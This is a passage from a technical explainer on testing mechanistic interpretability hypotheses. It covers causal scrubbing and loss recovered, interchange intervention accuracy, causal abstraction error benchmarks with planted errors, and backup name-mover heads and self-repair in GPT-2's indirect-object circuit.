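Redwood Research's example has three numbers as input. Let the task be to say whether the first or the second exceeds 3. Under the hypothesis, node A checks the first number, node B checks the second, and node D reports whether either check succeeded. A fourth node, C, also feeds D but is irrelevant, as is the third number. One scrub of the reference (5, 6, 7), whose answer is "true", could go as follows:

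| Node | Requirement | Input drawn | Numbers the node receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | first or second above 3, like (5, 6, 7) | (8, 0, 4) | none directly |
| A | first above 3, like (8, 0, 4) | (9, 2, 1) | (9, 4, 1) |
| B | second not above 3, like (8, 0, 4) | (1, 3, 8) | (8, 3, 2) |
| C | none | (2, 9, 0) | (2, 9, 0) |

Node A keeps the 9 from its new input, because the first number affects its output, and takes the other two numbers from a random input. B likewise keeps only the 3. If the hypothesis is true, A outputs "true", B outputs "false" and D outputs "true". D's output is correct for (5, 6, 7), although the network never received that input.

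A network in which A alone checks both numbers and D copies A's result also answers every ordinary question correctly. But if the reference is (1, 2, 7), whose answer is "false", A might receive (2, 8, 1), where only the 2 had to meet a requirement. The 8 makes A output "true", so the scrubbed network gets the answer wrong.

The score, loss recovered, places the scrubbed network's average loss on a scale between a baseline and the original network:

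loss recovered = (L_scrubbed − L_baseline) / (L_original − L_baseline) × 100%.

The baseline is usually the loss after shuffling the correct answers among the inputs. If each wrong answer counts as a loss of 1 and the numbers are random digits from 0 to 9, the network in which A computes the whole answer has an original loss of 0, a scrubbed loss of 0.192 and a baseline of 0.269. The hypothesis therefore recovers 29 per cent of the loss. The scrubbed network still gives the right answer 81 per cent of the time, but because most answers are "true", shuffling alone would leave 73 per cent correct. Loss recovered can be negative or exceed 100 per cent, so it is not a true share.

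Giving every route its own input unfolds the graph into a tree, which can become very large. The two-layer network above has four routes, and each further layer doubles that number, so a 12-layer network of the same kind would have 4,096. Causal scrubbing reduces the computation by running the unmapped nodes that feed a given node on one shared input, but the computation can still grow exponentially with the size of the high-level graph. Path patching needs only two inputs per run because it involves no claims about which values are equivalent. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe it as a simpler special case of causal scrubbing.

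### Induction heads

Redwood Research tried the method on two small networks. One was a language model with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs. The behaviour they studied in it was induction, which means continuing a repeated sequence the way it continued before. For example, if a text contains "Dursley" and later "Durs", the model predicts "ley".

An attention head compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token, and copies values from the tokens that match best. In the standard account by Elhage and colleagues, a previous-token head in the first layer marks each token with the one before it. An induction head in the second layer then matches the current token to an earlier token marked with it, and copies that earlier token. The first hypothesis was therefore that the induction head's query and value depend only on the tokens themselves, and its key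 only on the previous-token head.

The researchers tested this at tokens where induction tends to help. The model's loss there was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when they gave its two induction heads a different text. They used 0.213 as the baseline, so a score of zero means that a hypothesis does no better than treating the induction heads as irrelevant. *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* reports these scores, in per cent:

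| Hypothesis | Query alone | Key alone | Value alone | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51 | 79 | 90 | 35 |
| First-layer heads may also pass on the current or previous token | 76 | 86 | 97 | 62 |
| Query and key may use the last three tokens | 87 | 91 | 97 | 76 |
| Four first-layer heads run unaltered for query and key | 98 | 97 | 97 | 91 |
| Three of those heads treated as if they attended only to the current token | 97 | 91 | 97 | 86 |

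The researchers preferred the last hypothesis to the one that scored 91 per cent, because the last is more specific and so permits more replacements. Choosing by score alone would favour vague hypotheses, since a hypothesis under which everything matters permits no replacements and always scores 100 per cent.

In 2023, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used path patching to re-examine induction in a model of the same design. Their version of the standard account explained 28.2 per cent. Adding routes from the current token and from recent tokens raised this to 55.2 per cent. Looking at individual predictions, they then found that one induction head also "parrots", making any token that has already appeared more likely to appear again. Adding the routes for this behaviour raised the figure to 73.5 per cent.

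The two sets of scores are not directly comparable. The 2023 study covered all tokens and counted every change in loss, up or down. Causal scrubbing compares average losses, so improvements on some inputs can hide damage on others. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* demonstrates that this can produce false positives. Both studies nevertheless found that the standard account left out most of what these induction heads contribute.

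### Balanced parentheses

Redwood Research's other network was a three-layer transformer that classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. A balanced string has as many opening as closing parentheses, and each closing parenthesis comes after the opening one it matches. The researchers had already studied the network by hand and believed that two heads checked the counts and a third checked the order.

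This hypothesis recovered 88 per cent of the loss. The score rose to 93 per cent when the researchers added that the first two heads also check whether the string starts with an opening parenthesis. The first score alone would not have revealed the omission, because strings that pass one check often pass the other, so a nearly correct variable scores well.

They next specified where the heads get their information. This lowered the score from 93 to 88 per cent for the first two heads. For the third head, the score fell to 77 per cent, then rose to 84 when they corrected their description of how an earlier head spreads its attention. With both sets of claims together, the score was 72 per cent. Testing that combined hypothesis meant mixing as many as 51 inputs in a single run, so small errors had many chances to affect the answer.

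The loss-recovered metric can make such a result look better than it is. The original network was right on 99.99 per cent of strings and the scrubbed one on 82 per cent, while shuffled answers would be right on 61 per cent. Measured by accuracy, the final hypothesis closed only a little over half of the gap between shuffled answers and the original network.

A few months later, one of the authors commented on Redwood Research's post that they had been wrong to think they knew what "loss explained" meant. A score of 95 per cent would have suggested to them that an explanation was basically correct, but they did not know how to interpret much lower scores. Another comment there shows that Buck Shlegeris came to see the negative results as the main contribution. Those results led the team to abandon interpretability. Others had more success with small networks, and a hypothesis about how one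 such network performs modular arithmetic held up well. The method also partly inspired automated circuit discovery.

Causal scrubbing remains a hard test to pass. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) studies networks built to be easier to interpret, but its circuits do not fully pass, and the researchers validated them with mean ablation instead.

### Which test is strictest

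Full causal abstraction requires the network and the high-level graph to agree on every variable after every allowed intervention. Practical tests relax this requirement in different ways. Interchange interventions change the mapped sites but compare only the outputs. Causal scrubbing also compares only outputs, but it swaps activations that should be equivalent and resamples those that should be irrelevant, without ever changing the value of a high-level variable.

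Locally consistent abstraction checks one step at a time. It needs an explicit translation from activations to the values of each variable, which researchers can learn from data. For each variable, it then requires

rule(translated inputs) = translated result.

It checks the variable immediately after its inputs and does not follow the effect further. The table shows how four false graphs fare when researchers check local consistency on activations from ordinary runs.

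| What the network computes | High-level graph | Local consistency | Causal scrubbing | Interchange interventions | Full abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| average of two copies of S, plus x3 | one copy of S, plus x3 | passes | fails | fails | fails |
| average of two copies of S, plus x3 | larger of the two copies, plus x3 | passes | passes | fails | fails |
| S + 2·x3 − u, where u copies x3 | S + x3 | passes | fails | passes | fails |
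| S + x3, with an idle neuron stuck at 0 | S + x3, with the idle neuron standing for x1·x2 | fails | passes | passes | fails |

In the first row, both copies agree on ordinary inputs, so the graph's rule gives the right total and the local consistency check passes. Scrubbing resamples the copy that the graph omits, which changes the average and therefore the output.

The second graph includes both copies but takes the larger one, whereas the network averages them. Scrubbing may replace a copy that holds 3 only with another 3, so the larger copy and the average never differ. An interchange intervention can put 9 into one copy and leave 3 in the other. Both calculations then add a separate 3, so the graph predicts 9 + 3 = 12, while the network outputs 6 + 3 = 9.

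The third network is the one that had an IIA of 100 per cent despite an omitted neuron. Scrubbing resamples u, and if u becomes 9 on the base (1, 2, 3), the output falls from 6 to 0. In the last row, the graph contains a variable that the network never computes. The graph's output rule ignores that variable, so tests that compare only outputs cannot detect the error. Checking local consistency can reveal it, because no translation turns a constant 0 into the changing product x1·x2.

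Full abstraction is therefore the strictest of the four tests, and none of the other three implies another. If full abstraction held for every possible setting of the activations, the graph would pass the other tests too. But researchers can only test a sample of settings, and they usually take replacement activations from real inputs. Under that restriction, scrubbing can create combinations of activations that ordinary swaps cannot, because its unfolded graph lets a node send different values to different destinations.

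The tests also treat small errors differently. Suppose a network simulates a double pendulum, whose motion is chaotic, and the high-level graph does the same calculation slightly less precisely. Each step is almost exactly right, so the local consistency error is small. Over a long simulation, the errors grow until the graph's final positions are unrelated to the network's, and a test that compares only final outputs would reject the graph.

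## Checking what the score leaves untested

Because causal scrubbing compares average losses, a false hypothesis can pass if the replacements help on some inputs as much as they hurt on others. Suppose a network has a loss of 1.0 on every input, and scrubbing lowers it to 0.5 on half of them and raises it to 1.5 on the rest. The average is still 1.0. If shuffled answers give a loss of 2.0, then

loss recovered = (1.0 − 2.0) / (1.0 − 2.0) × 100% = 100%,

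although the loss changed on every single input. Averaging the size of each change, instead of comparing the two averages, gives 0.5 and reveals the problem.

### Errors that cancel

The 2023 demonstration of this cancellation used small synthetic graphs, so the right explanation was known in advance. The first graph added four digits from left to right. Causal scrubbing sensibly ranked 24 hypotheses about this graph, one for each order in which it might add the digits. Swapping the first two digits did not raise the loss, since x0 + x1 = x1 + x0, and the loss grew as the hypothesis got more of the steps wrong.

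False positives appeared when the network itself made mistakes. In one example, the task is to add up a list of digits followed by a final number that is either +1 or −1. The network adds everything correctly and then adds 2 by mistake, so it is always off by 2. The false hypothesis is that the final number is irrelevant, which allows scrubbing to replace it with the final number of a random input:

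| Final number | Replacement | Share of runs | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 25% | 2 | 2 |
| −1 | −1 | 25% | 2 | 2 |
| +1 | −1 | 25% | 2 | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | 25% | 2 | 4 |
| **Average** | | | **2** | **2** |

Shuffled answers give an average error of 6, so the hypothesis recovers 100 per cent of the loss, even though the network's output changed in half of the runs.

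A second network should report whether two bits differ, but it just returns the first bit and is right half of the time. Under the false hypothesis that it returns the second bit, scrubbing randomises the first, and the network is still right half of the time. (Shuffled answers are right just as often, so loss recovered would be 0/0 here, and the unchanged loss is the only thing in the hypothesis's favour.)

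Both networks made mistakes that a replacement could repair. If a network has zero loss on every input, replacements can't lower the loss, so there are no decreases to cancel out increases. Language models never reach zero loss, because nobody can predict every next word of a text.

Redwood Research chose the average deliberately, because some of what a network does may be noise, and a score that compared every output would require a hypothesis to explain that noise too. Redwood gives the example of a randomly initialised network, which produces detailed outputs while doing nothing interesting. This is a good reason to use the average when explaining why the average loss is low, but a weaker one when explaining what the network computes, because a component whose effects cancel out on one dataset may consistently help or hurt on another.

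Comparing the losses input by input would expose both false hypotheses. IIA already compares the network with the graph on each pair before averaging, so one pair cannot offset another. *Bucketing the Good Apples* goes further and replaces the average with sets of inputs within which every swap succeeds for every variable in the graph.

Another proposal is to score the worst experiment that the hypothesis permits. If the final number in the list is irrelevant, a researcher may replace it with whichever value raises the error most. On inputs that end in −1, always replacing the −1 with +1 raises the error from 2 to 4. But the maximum is a poor measure of how wrong the hypothesis is overall, because one bad swap in a million can produce the same maximum as half a million bad swaps.

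Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) that the worst case for published circuits can be far from the average. They examined three such circuits. Two are in GPT-2 small, where one handles the indirect-object sentences and the other completes phrases such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to 17" with a later year. The third is in a small attention-only model and predicts which parameter comes next in the documentation of a Python function. They replaced the activations outside each circuit with those from another input, then measured how far the resulting probabilities were from the full model's using KL divergence, which is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

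| Circuit | Average | 99th percentile | Worst of a million pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later year | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Function documentation | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Indirect objects | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |

The year circuit held up best, with the same most likely answer as the full model even in its ten worst cases. The worst cases for the indirect-object circuit often involved a kiss or a necklace, and the researchers suspect that parts of GPT-2 outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. For the documentation circuit, seven of the ten worst cases used the same replacement input, which shifted the answer towards a parameter called "file" that was not in the original input.

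They also drew replacements from a wider range of inputs than earlier tests had. In the original indirect-object dataset, the sentences in each pair differed only in their names, so components outside the circuit still received the right object and place.

### What the output does not reveal

A hypothesis can also be correct but coarser than it needs to be. Suppose a network computes whether 1/x0 is less than 1/x1, and a researcher proposes that it checks whether x0 is greater than x1. The two tests always agree for digits from 1 to 9, so causal scrubbing gives the hypothesis a perfect score. The hypothesis correctly describes what this part of the network outputs for those digits, but a reader could easily conclude that the network compares the two numbers directly, when it computes their reciprocals first. The difference matters on other inputs. If x0 is −1 and x1 is 2, the network outputs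 yes, because −1 is less than ½, while the proposed rule gives no.

The researcher can make the hypothesis more specific by adding a variable for each reciprocal, and a test could then refute this more specific version. Similarly, "this part sorts the list" covers both quicksort and mergesort until the hypothesis includes the partly sorted lists produced along the way. Redwood Research openly allows a researcher to replace any function with another that gives the same output on every input, even a lookup table. It prefers more specific explanations, other things being equal, but does not define specificity.

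IIA has the same limitation. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, point out that the score uses only the high-level graph's output after a swap, never the graph's variables, rules or arrows. They therefore do without the graph. For the benchmark's multiple-choice questions, they supply only the letters in each question and the rule that, after a swap, the model should choose the base's letter at the source's position.

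The subspace learned from this scored 92 per cent on Gemma-2 and 91 per cent on Llama-3.1 at the best layer. With equal data and training, DAS, which has the full graph, scored 93 and 91. A high score is therefore evidence that the subspace affects the answer as a position variable would, but not evidence about how the model computes the position.

The choice of variable also matters, because a variable close to the output can score well in almost any network that solves the task. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) tested the standard algorithm for indirect-object sentences in ordinary GPT-2 and in a version trained further to concentrate the behaviour in its circuit. IIA was 99.5 per cent in both models for the heads that deliver the name to the output. For the heads that feed them and suppress the repeated name, it was 64.5 per cent in ordinary GPT-2 and 93 per cent in the retrained version.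 A researcher who tested only the final step would have concluded that the algorithm fits both models equally well.

### Six planted errors

In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of ten simulated systems with known explanations to find out which scores can detect a false one. One system is a box of 128 interacting particles, and its high-level graph is the gas law that relates pressure, volume and temperature. Others include a population of predators and prey, an early microprocessor, and a transformer whose weights a compiler generated from a known program. Each system comes with a correct graph, an alignment map and several deliberately broken versions.

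They tried more than thirty scores. Those that compare only outputs, or only the information that internal states contain, did not reliably separate correct explanations from broken ones. Scores based on causal abstraction did best. The researchers' own score, the causal abstraction error (CAE), works as follows:

1. Choose one or more variables in the high-level graph and set each to a random value from its full range.
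2. Set the low-level variables that represent them to matching values.
3. In some of the draws, also overwrite the unmapped variables with noise. Nothing changes in the high-level graph, which treats them as irrelevant.
4. Run both, translate the low-level result into high-level values, and measure the distance between the two results.
5. Average this distance over many draws.

A variant starts from random low-level settings and translates them upwards. Unlike an interchange intervention, both versions require the researcher to supply an explicit translation between low-level states and high-level values. Méloux and colleagues wrote these translations by hand for their simulated systems. For a language model, a researcher would usually have to learn them from data, which adds another assumption.

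The researchers also built six small experiments, each with one planted error. In each, the false graph matched the system as long as nobody intervened. They counted an error as detected if a score differed significantly between the correct and false versions over 100 runs, so a small but consistent difference was enough.

| Planted error | What the system does | What the false graph claims | IIA | CAE without step 3 | Full CAE |
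|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden confounder | an unmapped resource r multiplies the number of prey by 1 + γr | r has no effect | missed | missed | detected |
| Backup route | Y = M or (A xor B) | Y = M | missed | missed | detected |
| Wrong intermediate value | m = 2x, z = m + 3 | m = 3x, z = ⅔m + 3 | missed | detected | detected |
| False arrow | m = 2x + 1, y = 3x + 2 | y = 1.5m + 0.5 | detected | detected | detected |
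| Unused values | m is only ever 0 or 2; y is true if m is at least 2 | y is true if m is at least 1 | detected | detected | detected |
| Missing arrow | m = 2x + 1, y = 1.5m + 0.5 | y = 3x + 2 | missed | detected | detected |

IIA misses the wrong intermediate value because it compares only the outputs after a swap, not the values swapped. With a base of x = 1 and a source of x = 4, the system copies m = 8 and outputs 11, while the graph copies m = 12 and also outputs ⅔ · 12 + 3 = 11. If the researcher instead sets m to 6 in both, the system outputs 9 and the graph outputs 7. Whether the mismatch is a real error depends on the alignment map. If the map may rescale values, an 8 in the system can stand for a 12 in the graph, and the graph is correct. The benchmark fixes the map in advance, which makes the graph false.

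The IIA results also depend on how the researchers ran the swaps. In the missing-arrow case, with a base of x = 1 and a source of x = 3, copying m = 7 into the base makes the system output 11, while the false graph still predicts 5. An ordinary interchange intervention would therefore expose that error. It would not expose the error in the unused-values case, because the two rules disagree only at m = 1, which never occurs in a source run. With these interventions, IIA would still detect two of the six errors, but a different two.

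### The backup route

In the backup-route experiment, the false graph has Y copying M and treats two unmapped variables, A and B, as irrelevant. The system actually computes

Y = M or (A xor B),

where "A xor B" is true if exactly one of the two is true. On every ordinary input A equals B, so Y equals M. The table shows what happens when M is false (0) and a researcher changes A and B.

| Change | A | B | A xor B | Graph's Y | System's Y |
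|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both together | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A alone | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B alone | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A test exposes the route only if it changes A or B without changing the other. It must also start from a case where M is false, because when M is true, Y is true whatever happens to A and B. If a researcher draws M, A and B independently and at random, a quarter of the draws reveal the error.

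An interchange intervention on M leaves A and B unchanged. Causal scrubbing replaces both, but normally with activations from the same random input. A and B are equal on that input, so causal scrubbing would also pass the false graph. Redwood Research considers it reasonable to draw irrelevant activations from separate inputs, which makes the hypothesis more specific by permitting more swaps. It does not do this for every node, partly because a network may need some of the usual correlations among its activations.

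Separate inputs would expose this route only if A and B are both 1 on some real inputs and both 0 on others. If A and B are 0 on every real input, every replacement value is also 0, and only an artificial value can open the route. The noise in CAE supplies such values.

Artificial values can also count against a correct graph. In the experiment with unused values, the noise sometimes pushed the system into states it never reaches by itself. This raised the correct graph's error and made the false graph harder to distinguish from it.

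The evidence for adding noise comes mostly from the planted errors. In most of the ten larger systems, Méloux and colleagues either mapped each variable or set it aside as internal, so step 3 had nothing to disturb. The backup route is artificial, though language models do contain backup components.

### How many swaps a test needs

A test that can detect an error still needs a draw that triggers it. If the graph is wrong on a share p of interventions, the chance that n independent draws all miss the error is

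(1 − p)^n.

If an error affects a fraction p of interventions, the chance that n random draws all miss it falls to 5 per cent when n is about 3/p. Reaching that level takes 29 draws for an error that affects 10 per cent of interventions, 299 for one that affects 1 per cent, and 2,995 for one that affects 0.1 per cent.

Méloux and colleagues checked this relationship on transformers compiled from a program that ranks the numbers in a list. Their false graph was wrong only when the first number was the smallest, which happens in one out of ℓ lists of length ℓ. As ℓ went from 2 to 15, the number of interventions needed for a 95 per cent chance of detecting the error rose in proportion. That number depended on how rare the case was, not on the transformer's size. Common errors take few interventions to find, and 30 were enough for most of the benchmark's systems.

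This calculation assumes that the correct graph never fails a swap. If it would match only 85 per cent of swaps, roughly as in the Alpaca study, a single mismatch does not show that a graph is wrong. An extra error on 1 per cent of swaps would then lower IIA only from 85 to 84 per cent, and measuring IIA to within one percentage point, with 95 per cent confidence, takes about 4,900 independent swaps.

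Reusing inputs makes a sample look larger than it is. Pairing 1,000 bases with 1,000 sources produces a million swaps, but a rare kind of sentence missing from those inputs will be missing from every swap. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso therefore treat their million pairs as only 1,000 independent samples when they calculate confidence. Worst-case scores require especially large samples. By their formula, a researcher needs about 1,050 independent samples for a 95 per cent chance of a valid upper limit on the 99th percentile, and about 31,000 for the 99.9th percentile with 99.9 per cent confidence.

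If the sample excludes the inputs that trigger an error, p is zero for that sample, and drawing more inputs the same way will not reveal the error. For instance, the indirect-object dataset has only eight objects that one person can give to another, so the circuit may do worse on untested objects.

In the multiple-choice task, Muratore and Mathis learned subspaces for the answer's position in Gemma-2 from questions with lettered options, then relabelled some options with digits. When only the source had digits, the swap still moved the answer to the right position in 92 to 96 per cent of cases. When the base had digits, it did so in only 45 to 49 per cent, although Gemma-2 answered 95 per cent of digit-labelled questions correctly. Subspaces from DAS behaved the same way. Gemma-2 apparently does not rely on this subspace alone when the options have digits, which a test restricted to letters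 could not have shown.

Searching for damaging interventions can find rare errors with fewer runs than choosing interventions at random. However, *Adversarial Causal Intervention Falsification* (2026) warns that ordinary p-values are invalid when a researcher uses the same data to choose an intervention and to test it. The largest of many noisy differences will look like evidence against the graph even if the graph is correct. The researcher should therefore repeat the chosen intervention on inputs not used in the search.

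CAE evaluates a graph together with the alignment map that the researcher supplies, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that someone could contrive a map complicated enough for a false graph to pass. Neither a larger sample nor a better search can rule this out. Assigning each low-level variable to at most one high-level variable, disturbing the unmapped variables, and intervening on several variables at once all make it harder, but not impossible.

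## Checking for backup components and interactions

A network can have two routes to the same output, each sufficient on its own. Suppose Y = A or B, and both A and B are 1 on an ordinary input. If a researcher replaces A with a 0 from another input, Y stays 1 because B is still 1. Replacing only B also leaves Y unchanged. A researcher who tested one component at a time would therefore leave both out of the high-level graph. These routes differ from ones that are inactive on all ordinary inputs, because the model uses them or can use them when the other route fails.

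The result depends on the direction of the swap. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish two directions. Both need a clean input that produces the behaviour and a corrupted input that does not. Noising puts a corrupted activation into the clean run to test whether a component is necessary. Denoising puts a clean activation into the corrupted run to test whether the component is sufficient. If A and B are both 0 in the corrupted run, restoring either one alone brings Y back to 1, so the separate effects sum to 2, twice the total effect.

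| Rule | Noising A, B | Sum | Denoising A, B | Sum | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y = A or B | 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Y = A and B | 1, 1 | 2 | 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Y = A + B | 1, 1 | 2 | 1, 1 | 2 | 2 |

In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) uses an example from philosophy to distinguish two kinds of redundancy. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. If the rocks hit at the same time, this is overdetermination. If Suzy's rock hits first, but Billy's would otherwise have broken the bottle, this is preemption. Mueller knew of cases of preemption in language models but no confirmed cases of overdetermination. Components that act together usually add to each other's effects, so each can still be detected by itself.

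### The indirect-object circuit

The best-known case of preemption comes from GPT-2 small. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how it completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A logit is the score a model gives a possible next token before converting scores to probabilities. They measured performance by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus that of the repeated one. The difference averaged 3.56, and GPT-2 small gave the right name the higher logit 99.3 per cent of the time.

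A simple algorithm for the task is to find the names, discard the repeated one and output the other. Working backwards from the output with path patching, the researchers assigned 26 of the model's 144 attention heads to seven roles in this algorithm:

| Role | Heads | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | mark the token after the first "John" with "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | at the second "John", attend to the first and pass on its position |
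| Induction | 4 | pass on the same position by using the previous-token heads' mark |
| S-inhibition | 4 | move this information to the last token, which turns the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | contribute more directly to the output when the name movers are missing |

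Most roles had several heads, so the researchers removed all three name movers at once to check whether they had missed any others with the same role. They used mean ablation, replacing each head's activation with its average over similar sentences with three different names. The logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. Using path patching, they then found other heads that affected the output directly, and they called the eight strongest "backup name movers". Four of these closely resembled the name movers, two attended equally to both names, and two attended mainly to the repeated name.

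Removing every head outside the circuit left the logit difference within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, a circuit faithfulness of 87 per cent. But a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads was about as faithful. Like the path-patching score, circuit faithfulness tests only whether the listed components are sufficient, so it cannot detect a backup component missing from the list.

Wang and colleagues therefore added a test of completeness. For every set K of components in the circuit, removing K from the circuit should leave about the same performance as removing K from the whole model. A circuit that contains only route A fails this test, because removing A leaves the circuit with nothing while the model still works through B. There are too many sets to try them all. Removing random sets, or all the components with one role, produced only small gaps between the circuit and the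 model, but a search for damaging sets found a gap of 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original logit difference. The circuit is therefore incomplete even with its eight backups, and the researchers could not interpret most of the sets that showed this.

The circuit did lead them to a weakness in the model. Because the circuit relies on detecting a repeated name, they repeated both names by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day". GPT-2 then preferred the wrong name 23 per cent of the time, compared with 0.4 per cent when the extra sentence repeated "John" instead.

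### How much later components compensate

Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. But *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found similar behaviour in a seven-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla trained without dropout. In this behaviour, called self-repair, later components change in ways that partly make up for the loss when a researcher removes an earlier one.

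McGrath and colleagues removed one layer at a time on 1,209 factual prompts and compared the layer's direct effect on the answer's logit with the total effect of removing it, which includes the response of later layers. In most layers the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large, because removing a layer may also disrupt later ones. A later attention layer contributed more than before, and late MLPs that normally lower the answer's logit lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, a linear relation between the direct effect and the compensation explained 92 per cent of the variance.

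Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads from several families of models and tested them on general text. For each token they calculated

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect.

If a head's direct effect on the logit is 0.5 but removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair has been found in many later heads, but its size varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes it exceeded the original effect, so removing the head improved the prediction.

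Some of this compensation comes from normalisation and erasure rather than a second route. Before a model calculates its logits, a normalisation step called LayerNorm divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head often shrinks the stream, so LayerNorm amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this alone offsets around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect, though they treat the figure as a rough indication. Erasure occurs when a later component cancels part of an earlier one's output. If one component adds 1 to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the first also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3.

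Erasure of this kind is common in unaltered models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the directions in which successive layers change the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer partly reversed the previous layer's change, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, where −1 means exactly opposite directions. Larger contributions from the earlier layer were reversed more, so weakening that layer should also weaken the correction. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show the pattern, so it cannot explain the backup heads in GPT-2.

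The backup name movers may not act only as backups either. Rushing and Nanda observed them copying names on ordinary text with every other head intact. They suggest that several heads can copy a name, and that the earliest one to do so sends a signal that keeps later heads from copying it too. If so, a graph that omits the backups could describe the model well on the indirect-object sentences but fail on other text that mentions names.

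### Where the interaction enters

Backup heads are one example of a more general problem, that a component's effect can depend on what the rest of the network is doing. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* analyses this problem with causal mediation analysis, the statistical method that separates indirect effects, which pass through a mediator variable, from direct effects, which bypass it. Here the mediator is the patched component, and the direct route is the residual stream around it and the other heads in its layer.

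As before, let N(b, s) be the network's output on base b when the component's activation comes from source s. Noising and denoising then measure

natural indirect effect = N(clean, clean) − N(clean, corrupted)

pure indirect effect = N(corrupted, clean) − N(corrupted, corrupted)

(Judea Pearl, who introduced the natural indirect effect in 2001, used the name for the second quantity.) The difference between the two is the interaction:

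interaction = N(clean, clean) − N(clean, corrupted) − N(corrupted, clean) + N(corrupted, corrupted).

The natural indirect effect is therefore the pure indirect effect plus the interaction. In the earlier example with h = 2x and y = h·x, take 4 as the clean input and 1 as the corrupted one:

| Input on the bypass | h from 4 | h from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 · 4 = 32 | 2 · 4 = 8 |
| 1 | 8 · 1 = 8 | 2 · 1 = 2 |

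Noising h has an effect of 32 − 8 = 24 and denoising it has an effect of 8 − 2 = 6, so interaction accounts for 18 of the 24. For Y = A or B, noising A has an effect of 0 and denoising it has an effect of 1, so the interaction is −1 and cancels the pure effect. For Y = A and B, the interaction is +1 and accounts for the entire effect of noising A.

The size of the interaction depends on how far the component's output changes between the two inputs (δ_M), how far the bypass changes (δ_B), and how strongly the later layers curve, which their matrix of second derivatives H describes:

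interaction = δ_Mᵀ · H · δ_B,

with H averaged over the region between the four runs. In the example, h changes by 6, x changes by 3 and the relevant second derivative is 1, which gives 18 again. If later layers simply add the two contributions, the interaction is zero.

Researchers often benchmark their methods on transformers compiled from known programs, but the interaction was practically zero throughout 99 of 129 such models. A method may therefore do well on compiled models and still misjudge the components of a trained one.

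### Heads that drop out of the ranking

The researchers measured all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of indirect-object sentences, using corrupted sentences with three different names. The table gives some of the effects on the logit difference. Head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9.

| Head | Role | Pure effect | Interaction | Natural effect | Rank by pure effect | Rank by natural effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
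| 9.9 | name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| 9.6 | name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| 9.0 | backup | 0.076 | −0.100 | −0.024 | 12 | 128 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| 5.5 | induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| 3.0 | duplicate-token | 0.000 | 0.544 | 0.544 | 63 | 5 |

Noising, the usual way to rank components, makes the strongest name mover look minor and the second strongest look harmful. It ranks heads 8.6 and 5.5 highest, although almost all of their scores come from interactions with other heads. These two heads matter to the task, but only when other heads are present to use their information.

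Ranking heads by denoising removes the interaction but misses most of the previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads. Noising ranks all nine of these heads in the top 26, whereas denoising ranks only head 5.5 there. These heads help to detect repetition, and the corrupted sentence has no repeated name, so restoring just one of them has little effect.

Another option is to use more similar sentences, which makes δ_M and δ_B smaller. When the corrupted sentence only swaps the two names, the rank correlation between the two measures rises from 0.51 to 0.92 (1 would mean identical rankings). But both sentences now contain a repeated name, and none of the four induction heads ranks in the top 26 under noising. The rankings agree more closely because the comparison no longer tests part of the mechanism.

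Patching several heads together introduces interactions among them. Replacing the 26 heads of the circuit lowers the logit difference by 4.75, but replacing all 144 lowers it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads raise the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact and lower it by 1.08 when the circuit has been replaced, so no single number describes their contribution. Testing every combination would account for all interactions, but 144 heads have about 2 × 10^43 possible combinations.

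### Patching in both directions and in groups

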